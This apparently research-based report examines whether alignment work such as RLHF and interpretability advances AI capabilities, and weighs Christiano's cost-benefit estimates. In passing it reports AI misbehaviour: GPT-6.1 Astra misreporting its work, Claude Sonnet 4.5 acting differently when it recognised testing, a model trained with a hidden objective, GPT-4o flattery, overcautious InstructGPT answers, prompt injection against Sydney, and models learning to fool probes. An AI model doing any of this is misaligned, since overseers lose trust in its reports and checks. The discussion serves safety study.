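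The small model's result is limited evidence of a gain in capabilities, because contractors were judging which answer they liked better and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all. A blog post written soon afterwards, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, read too much into it, claiming that even people interested only in capabilities should pay attention because InstructGPT had reached "equal performance" with about 100 times fewer parameters. RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into step three, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. A check of general capabilities like the one Hendrycks and Mazeika propose would have found little to worry about.

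The commercial case was much stronger. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. By adding less than 2% to the original computation, OpenAI got a model that suited its customers' requests far better. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for those customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That is a respectable argument for funding alignment, but it is also an example of alignment work advancing capabilities.

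InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. On tasks where the model should use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and much more than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased. The researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and they said the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

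### How much did ChatGPT matter?

OpenAI used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, a model for developers, and ChatGPT, which it released a few days later at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. That month Christiano argued in his post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitating good examples works nearly as well and other companies would have used RLHF once it mattered. He also thought safety research as a whole contributes only a small part of capabilities progress.

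Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that he was very confused by this, since RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that effect to RLHF.

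Christiano thought the sum unreasonable at first. If ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion of investment, he asked, how much did the transformer design deserve, or Google's decisions, or the existence of OpenAI? He suspected that crediting each of them this way would explain far more variation in investment than there was. Another reader pointed out that separate effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If two founders could not have started a company without each other, each one's effect is the company's whole value, so their effects add up to twice that value.

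Habryka then explained his $10 billion figure. He put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year and guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion. One reader thought the base figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would together invest more like $50 billion in 2023. If total investment was smaller, $10 billion is harder to believe but would be a larger share of it.

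With the larger total, Christiano accepted the $10 billion, which amounted to 2% to 5% more investment. He thought this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He did not show a calculation, but a simple one gives a similar answer. If AI investment doubles every year, raising it permanently by 2% puts it about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and raising it by 5% puts it nearly four weeks ahead. AI progress also depends on things other than money, so the effect on timelines should be smaller.

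The two men were often estimating different things, as a comparison of their figures shows:

| Who | What might have sped up AI | Effect on timelines |
|---|---|---:|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment in a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more total AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The ChatGPT release as a whole | 1–4 weeks |
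| Habryka | The investment and competition caused by ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically. Neither man claimed much precision. Christiano called the estimate of his own work a wild guess. He added it in a footnote after Habryka and Michael Nielsen read the post in very different ways.

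A few weeks may be the wrong thing to measure. Habryka worried at least as much that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI companies and expected them to make regulation harder. Another reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. Christiano thought it reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT a "really destructive decision", but he was defending RLHF and did not accept that it was to blame for the harm from ChatGPT.

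Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which by his estimate would mean RLHF sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano believed that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, in which case RLHF added almost nothing.

### Would supervised training have worked as well?

The best controlled comparison comes from the InstructGPT experiment. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. If RLHF had added nothing, the figure would have been around 50%. Supervised fine-tuning alone therefore did not work quite as well as RLHF in 2022, but it was still a large improvement on GPT-3, and the difference may not have mattered for many purposes.

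Christiano relied instead on a comparison of text-davinci-003 with its predecessor, text-davinci-002. He had seen tests suggesting that the newer model was a real but modest improvement. One user disagreed. That user had found the older model unimpressive in several small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT plainly better at conversation on the day it came out. Others noted that OpenAI might have changed the training data or used additional methods, so nobody outside the company could say how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

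A more basic problem with this comparison is that text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings. OpenAI used supervised training on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, which some researchers count as a kind of reinforcement learning. If this was the realistic alternative to RLHF, then developers would still have had most of the idea without RLHF.

The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, known as Sydney, looked like a natural experiment. Zvi Mowshowitz described it in *AI #1* as sometimes "more than a little bit unhinged", and the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that, if so, the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

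The Bing case is weak evidence for this. Branwen was guessing about the training, and one reader who found the guess plausible took it to mean that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, for example, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users tried to manipulate it by planting pages for it to find. Habryka agreed that poor data might explain the result, but he was sceptical enough to offer a bet. "Unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft kept the chatbot running with a limit on conversation length.

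Another commenter suggested that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. This explanation fits most of the evidence here, and it would make Christiano right about average quality and Habryka right about what was holding up sales. The commenter called it a "pretty uninformed" guess, and the InstructGPT results can't settle it because they come from ordinary customer requests, not from attempts to make the model misbehave.

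Several readers doubted that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success at all. ChatGPT was free and had a simple chat window, and most people didn't know how good language models already were. Christiano expected the public to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. RLHF made ChatGPT better, but it's hard to believe that it accounts for half of its success.

### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano thought RLHF was highly replaceable, meaning that someone else would very likely have done the work if its developers had not. In his view, people were "definitely" going to do it sooner or later, and John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found it or something equally good.

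Earlier research gives some support for this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to at least 2009, and say they took the same basic approach as two earlier papers. Their main contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. DeepMind also had an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), an essay published by MIT, lists it alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

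Habryka answered that the other teams were not independent. Anthropic employed many of the people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and Schulman was himself motivated by safety. The objection also applies to Sparrow, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. None of these examples shows that a company with no connection to the alignment researchers would have developed RLHF by 2022.

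Christiano's own account of the history also counts against the idea that others would soon have developed the method. If most researchers thought it impractical before 2017, they were unlikely to try it that year. They might well have tried it later, once language models were good enough to sell and developers wanted them to behave well. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible to me than no delay or a permanent one, though this can't be tested.

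In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), the alignment company Conjecture attacked this whole line of argument. It argued that so few people work at the frontier of machine learning that they miss ideas that look obvious afterwards, and that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused them in this way. Both points are fair. Conjecture also argued that because progress grows exponentially, a small advance early on brings catastrophe "significantly earlier". This doesn't follow. If researchers move an exponential curve forward by one week, it reaches every later level, including the dangerous one, one week sooner. The two curves grow further apart in capability but stay one week apart in time. An early advance does more damage only if it also speeds up later progress, for example by drawing in new competitors, which was Habryka's concern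 about ChatGPT.

Conjecture also rejected Christiano's claim about "overhang", meaning a model's unnoticed or unused abilities. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly once they saw what it could do. Conjecture replied that drawing out a model's unused abilities is just another way of advancing capabilities. It gave the example of asking a model to reason step by step, a trick a small group of hobbyists knew for years before AI companies began training models to do it. ChatGPT did surprise people, as Christiano's argument would predict, but no one knows whether a later surprise would have been worse.

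### Can replaceable work do any good?

One reader objected to Christiano's replaceability defence, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did neither harm nor good, and that if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Habryka similarly complained that people had told him in earlier conversations both that RLHF would happen without them and that their work on it made an important difference.

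Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that even if RLHF had a negative effect, one would still have to weigh it against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma offers too few options. If another team would have produced RLHF two years later, Christiano's team is responsible for two years of its commercial use and two years of research into its faults. A shorter delay would reduce both, but not necessarily in proportion. From 2017 to 2020 companies were earning little from chatbots, so having RLHF early did little to increase investment, while alignment researchers could already use it. Work done well before an idea becomes profitable may therefore have a better balance of benefit and harm than the same work done later.

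But the researchers have to use the head start well. Christiano had expected the more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break a problem into parts for human judges, to start working on fairly small models. He conceded that he was wrong about the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work did not succeed at the scale of GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on other problems. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

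He also thought that critics had chosen the wrong target, and that the bigger argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models. Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for this while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. Dario Amodei, who started OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, has since agreed with a colleague's account that the team worked on scaling models partly so that others would take its forecasts, and safety, seriously. If larger models did more than RLHF to make ChatGPT possible, the team's work on scaling may have been the more harmful spillover.

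### What RLHF has become

RLHF became the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, according to the survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. Researchers soon found ways to simplify it. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Another needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. By 2025 AI companies also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Human feedback is now one part of a longer training process and remains most useful where no automatic check exists.

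Training on human feedback has a mixed safety record, much as the InstructGPT paper suggested. Models trained on human ratings follow instructions better and make fewer things up, but they also learn what raters like. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, they got the answer that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. They suspected that the model had learned to be cautious about everything because contractors had followed instructions to reward cautious answers. The flattery that Ren and colleagues measured is a more serious version of the same fault.

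The harder cases that Christiano had in mind, where people can't easily judge the result, are still a problem. GPT-6.1 Astra's misreporting of its own work is a recent example. Human raters can reward an honest report only if they can tell that it is honest. Christiano wrote in 2023 that improving RLHF does not automatically count as alignment research, and that he was most interested in work on such tasks.

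## Has interpretability made models more capable?

Interpretability has made some models more capable, but the published gains are modest or come from small models, and none compares with what RLHF did for OpenAI's products. The concern is mostly about what better tools might do, and it has been less hypothetical since early 2026, because a well-funded start-up is developing interpretability tools for steering training.

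### Why understanding a model could help improve it

Nate Soares considers interpretability some of the best incremental safety research that many people can do. But in 2023 he warned that a better understanding of modern AI could help capabilities researchers improve it significantly. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights. If interpretability ever advances enough to affect humanity's chances of survival, he expects researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before their work saves anyone. An engineer who can find the part of a model that plans a deception can probably also find the part that plans a computer program and see why the program fails.

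*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* describes a more ordinary route, in which basic findings about neural networks give people new ideas for improving them. (In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out a model's internal computation step by step.) Other critics argue that capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers and have easier problems, so they will get more out of any finding that both groups can use. This doesn't quite follow, because engineers who already have ten ways to improve a model may gain little from an eleventh, while alignment researchers who have no workable method could gain a great deal from one.

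The usual answer is that interpretability has hardly helped capabilities so far. One alignment researcher doubted that anyone had used it to make a major advance that would not have happened anyway. A commenter on the publishing post saw no reason to think interpretability especially likely to raise capabilities. Others doubt that outsiders would know if it had. AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, and researchers don't cite everything that influences their work. A good linear algebra textbook, for example, has surely helped machine learning researchers, though nobody can name a model that it improved.

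Interpretability may also contribute more to capabilities in the future than it has so far. Engineers have mostly improved models by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. As models grow and each trial costs more, they have more reason to look inside a model for ideas before running trials.

### How an induction head works

The best-known case of spillover from interpretability starts with a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. Anthropic's researchers Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together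 to make "sat" the likely next word:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about the preceding token into each token. The word "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before it.
2. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, starts from the latest "cat" and looks for a token that followed an earlier "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability of that word.

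The same two steps work on a sequence of random tokens, so the model cannot simply be repeating a common phrase from its training data. These steps are a simple case of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that models with more than one layer acquired most of this ability in a short early period, just as induction heads formed. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they described their case as preliminary.

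A later experiment supports part of this claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled every induction head in three models and tested how well they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling an equal number of other heads made little difference. The claim about large models remains open because the task was artificial and the models tested were tiny by commercial standards.

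### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Transformers compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. In 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out what state space models lacked in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

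Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears within a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues cited the work by Olsson and colleagues as a reason to think tasks like these matter for language. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly on the induction-head task and made mistakes on associative recall. Fu and colleagues inferred that these designs had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across a text.

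They designed a new layer, H3, to do both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each made with its own learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying numbers in matching positions. The two SSM terms are small state space models that serve as memories. In the earlier example "a 2", the shift memory still holds "a" when the layer reads "2". Multiplying the two lets the layer store "2" as the token that followed "a", and the diagonal memory keeps that link for the rest of the text. When "a" comes up again, multiplying by Q lets the layer output the stored "2". An induction head does much the same, since it also links each token to the one before and looks up the link later.

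Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The hybrids in this table keep two ordinary attention layers.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
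| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | – | – | 19.6 |

They also trained larger hybrids, up to 2.7 billion parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the largest averaged 56.8% without worked examples, compared with 55.5% for OPT and 54.6% for GPT-Neo, two transformers of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. These are real gains, but GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, was about 65 times as large as the biggest H3 hybrid.

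### How much of H3 came from interpretability?

The induction-head finding gave Fu and colleagues a target. H3 solved the tasks and came within 0.4 points of the transformer's perplexity, compared with 3.4 for the best earlier state space model. But much of the rest of their work drew on other research. The associative recall task dates from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, six years before Olsson and colleagues published. The multiplications come from linear attention, an existing form of attention that takes less computation. Fu and colleagues also used hardware engineering to write a faster algorithm for running state space models on graphics chips, and they called this algorithm critical for reaching billions of parameters.

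The hybrids are even weaker evidence for interpretability's contribution. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but the Gated State Spaces hybrid beat it by 0.8 points, even though its main layer fails the induction-head task almost completely. The two attention layers probably supplied the missing recall. H3 therefore added only about 0.2 points over a hybrid without it. The tasks are also an imperfect guide to language ability, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but had better perplexity.

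Newer designs soon replaced H3. In 2023, Tri Dao, one of its two lead developers, helped create a successor called Mamba, which adapts H3's layer. Mamba's developers again used an induction-head task as a test. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) treated Mamba2 and a design called GDN as the state of the art among models of this kind. Nvidia has released open models that combine Mamba2 layers with a few attention layers, much like the H3 hybrid. So the finding about induction heads contributed to a line of research that companies now use, but each generation added ideas from elsewhere, and none has replaced the transformer.

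### Other gains from looking inside models

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), himself an interpretability researcher, disputes the complaint that the field has not led to improvements. In his earliest example, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a neural network relied on and used it to find a record-setting image classifier. He also cites extra "register" tokens, which improved image models, and better ways of encoding each word's position in a text, which helped make very long inputs possible for transformers.

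He also cites studies of "attention sinks". Attention heads often direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it is meaningless, because a standard head has to attend to something. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, give each head a learned way to attend to nothing, so analysis of model internals did inform the design of a major company's models. But researchers found the effect while studying how to run models efficiently, and safety researchers could not have prevented its discovery by withdrawing.

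Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include free-form analysis and informed trial and error. Almost any thoughtful improvement would count under that definition, so his list is more useful as a defence of the field than as a measure of spillover from safety research. Critics have more reason to worry about his advice to colleagues, which is to achieve more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". If they follow it, the field's past record will be a less reliable guide to its future effect on capabilities.

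Researchers can get similar gains without studying a trained model's internals. Allen-Zhu, who works at Meta, used artificial tasks to compare architectures and found that adding a simple component, the Canon layer, improved several of them. A Canon layer mixes each token with its near neighbours, which resembles the first step of an induction head. Canon layers raised linear attention models to roughly the level of Mamba2 and GDN. These tests were at academic scale, with models of around 1.3 billion parameters. Comparing architectures on artificial tasks looks much like the method behind H3, and Allen-Zhu presents it as a way to compare designs with little compute.

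Other research has produced understanding without a reported gain in capabilities. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer. It found that the training time before one appears grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Someone might use this to speed up training, but it would take much more work to get from a formula for a simplified model to a cheaper commercial one.

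*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, notes that models designed from the start to be understandable to people typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. However, researchers increasingly use interpretability to edit and steer models.

### Using interpretability to train models

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during model training. The company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire uses its tools in its own research and with customers to train models and to monitor them in use.

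Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers break the training update into parts they can label, such as mathematics and pirate speech, so that a developer can keep one and discard the other. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns it another way, but they say other algorithms succeed. They expect the approach to help align models, and also to let models learn from fewer examples and get much more out of the same computing power. These are mostly hopes so far, but a method that achieved both goals would by design also advance capabilities substantially.

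Goodfire's researchers have tested a related idea on hallucinations, the false claims that models make up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions, and a stronger model with web search marked the false claims.
2. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict those verdicts.
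3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves contributed 13 points, and the other 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Even the original Gemma hallucinated about 31% less when the researchers gave it the same monitor and inserted its corrections. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the monitor alongside the model.

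Gemma's scores on standard benchmarks held steady, so the method would pass a test for spillover like the one Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. But scoring a correction with probes was about 90 times cheaper than using the stronger model with web search, which may matter more for timelines. Open-ended work has no automatic check as cheap as those for mathematics problems. If probes can supply one for many tasks, interpretability will have removed an important limit on training. Prasad and colleagues have shown that probes can do so for one task, on one small model.

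| Case | Role of the analysis | Measured gain | Use in a leading company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Inspiration and test | Yes, up to 2.7 billion parameters | Not H3 itself; Nvidia uses its descendants |
| Attention sinks | Inspiration | Yes, according to Potts | Yes, in OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Canon layers | Tests similar to H3's, on artificial tasks | Yes, at academic scale | None known |
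| Timing of induction heads | Theory only | None reported | None known |
| Probes as rewards | Part of the training process | Yes, on a 12-billion-parameter model | None known |

The table probably understates what companies do in private, but it is still informative. Among the cases it lists, the clearest adoption came from research on efficiency, and the most direct use of interpretability is the most recent.

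### What interpretability has done for safety

Using interpretability in training could make it unreliable as a safety check. If developers reward a model for satisfying a probe, the model may learn to change the internal activity that the probe reads without changing its behavior. In the hallucination experiment, Prasad and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training could change its text but not the copy's internals. Goodfire reports that the probes still detected hallucinations in the trained model. A model could presumably still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy. Goodfire suggests that developers train with one set of tools and test with another, which would require companies to leave some useful tools out of training.

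Independent checks are valuable because a model may behave well only while someone is watching. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The exercise is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

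Anthropic used interpretability in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests harder to trust. Researchers found internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This would be hard to learn from the model's answers alone. Anthropic still released the model, so the audit gave better evidence about its safety but did not stop a dangerous release.

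A month before that audit, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. His example was GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering after an update in 2025. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. The Claude audit weakens his complaint, but it supplemented that kind of testing rather than replacing it.

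Barez, Wu and colleagues are also cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey from November 2026. They describe safety uses that include removing knowledge from a model, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. But they say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. The same tools can also help people weaken a model's safeguards.

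Goodfire's experiment is a reason to doubt the reassuring argument, made by some researchers, that tools too crude to make AI safe must also be too crude to make it much more capable. A probe that is right most of the time can be a useful training reward, because occasional errors average out over thousands of examples. But an auditor looking for a model that hides its intentions may need the probe to be right in the one case that matters.

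## When does the spillover outweigh the safety gained?

The best-known estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF. In 2023 he estimated that spillover from safety research does 1% to 10% as much harm as the research does good. By his estimate, the spillover would have to be at least ten times larger to cancel the benefit. Nate Soares had already argued that some safety work takes a fixed number of years, so no amount of other progress can make up for lost time. Both want dangerous AI to come later, but they disagree about how much harm ordinary safety work does by bringing it closer.

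### Which technology comes first?

Their disagreement builds on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought that someone would almost always develop a commercially valuable technology despite a ban, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons. *Differential technology development*, a later paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, says governments already do something similar with low-emission technologies and suggests that the approach may suit AI.

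The idea seems to justify alignment work even when it has a good deal of spillover. If a project brings a solution to alignment two months closer and powerful AI one month closer, the solution comes a month earlier relative to powerful AI, so the project looks worthwhile.

However, people often disagree about which technologies are protective. Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and because people would have to face its own dangers eventually. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now count building superintelligence as protective. His other examples include a missile shield, which defends a country but may also make it readier to strike first. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously"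 defensive, and others that they are "obviously" offensive. He doesn't reject differential technological development, but he wants independent people to keep re-evaluating what belongs in each category.

*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that, besides caring about the order in which technologies arrive, people may want a technology to arrive gradually, or simply later, so that work already under way has more time. The project that gained a month for alignment would still have left lawmakers with one month less. Whether that is a good trade depends on how valuable each of those months is.

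### Christiano's estimate

Christiano put numbers on the trade in a comment under Conjecture's post against accelerating AI, which had criticised his defence of RLHF. His model has three inputs:

- **A** is the size of the safety field relative to AI research as a whole. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety, and called this very conservative.
- **B** is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore spillover, relative to what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
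- **C** is the harm of speeding up capabilities by one month, relative to the good of speeding up safety research by one month. He guessed 10.

Multiplying them gives the cost of the spillover as a share of the benefit:

cost / benefit = A × B × C

Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers and 100 safety researchers, so A is 10%. In a month, the safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. They also advance capabilities as much as ten full-time capabilities researchers would, which is 1% of the field's monthly progress, or about seven hours' worth. If each hour of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, the spillover cancels 10% of the benefit. If A were 1%, it would cancel 1%.

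Christiano chose 10 for C because people use extra time for other useful things besides safety research. If governments, companies and the public are also preparing for AI, losing a month means losing a month of their preparation too. He thought C had been much lower in the past, when little useful preparation was happening, and expected it to rise as the rest of the world responded to AI.

His best guess for the harm was nearer 1%. He argued that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, because computing power, experience with products and a growing skilled workforce also contribute. Allowing for this would reduce his range from 1–10% to 0.3–3% (this report's calculation).

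### How large would the spillover have to be?

Christiano thought the most important disagreement was over the value of B. He believed many people in the safety community would put it at about 1, meaning that safety researchers advance capabilities as much as they would if they were trying to. He said these people often seemed to put it at 10 for "good alignment work". The table shows what those values would imply if C stays at 10.

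| B | Cost as a share of benefit, if A is 1% | Cost as a share of benefit, if A is 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 (Christiano) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

*The rows for B = 1 and B = 10 are own calculations.*

Spillover cancels out the safety gained when A × B × C = 1. That happens at B = 1 if safety researchers make up 10% of the field, and at B = 10 if they make up 1%. Christiano said that spillover would be worth thinking about if B were 1 and would become a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. That is too relaxed if safety researchers make up 10% of the field, because spillover would already cancel out all the safety gained at B = 1.

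B is an average, so a few people could account for most of it, even if a value of 10 sounds absurd for a typical researcher. If one safety researcher in a hundred advanced capabilities as much as a hundred ordinary capabilities researchers, and the other 99 contributed nothing, B would be 1 (own calculation). Keeping that one person's results private would then remove all of the spillover, while asking the other 99 to change topic wouldn't reduce it.

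RLHF offers a rough check on the model, because A × B, the capabilities progress that safety researchers cause per month of work, can be estimated directly from a known case. Oliver Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought AI at least four to eight weeks closer. About 280 weeks passed between the 2017 RLHF paper and the release of ChatGPT. Four to eight weeks is 1.4% to 2.9% of that period, which with C at 10 would cancel out 14% to 29% of the value of the field's work (own calculation). That loss is larger than Christiano's estimate but well short of break-even, even with figures from one of his critics.

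The check covers only spillover from RLHF. Some people in the field would also count the role of safety-minded researchers in creating OpenAI and Anthropic, which could easily outweigh the spillover from any single method. It is debatable whether founding a company that builds frontier models counts as safety research. Conjecture said in the same discussion that it worried most about people who advance capabilities deliberately and justify this as helping alignment. Christiano's model can't be used to defend them, since it covers only the by-products of safety work.

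Christiano also argued that safety research would lose a lot by avoiding risky topics. He guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics, where each extra person adds less. Taken literally, that is a loss of 60% to 120% of the field's output (own calculation). The upper figure is impossible, so the multiplier is only a rough guide. But even a 60% loss is six times the greatest harm from spillover in his model.

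That comparison applies to a whole field changing direction. A single researcher who leaves a crowded topic for a neglected one may lose little, and may even do more for safety. Christiano agrees that, other things being equal, people should choose topics that speed up capabilities as little as possible, but he doesn't think this should decide many choices.

A more serious weakness is that the model's measure of benefits assumes the safety field's work makes AI safer. Christiano acknowledged that many critics reject this assumption, but said they should then argue that the work doesn't help, because useless research would be a bad use of people's time even with no spillover. He is right that this is a separate objection, but it still affects the comparison, because a small spillover can outweigh a benefit close to zero.

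### Soares's argument about lost years

Soares thinks that most alignment research makes progress of the wrong kind. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research:

- People can do 900 of those person-years in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. A team of 180 could finish them in five years.
- The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Each piece has to proceed in sequence, so adding people doesn't shorten it.

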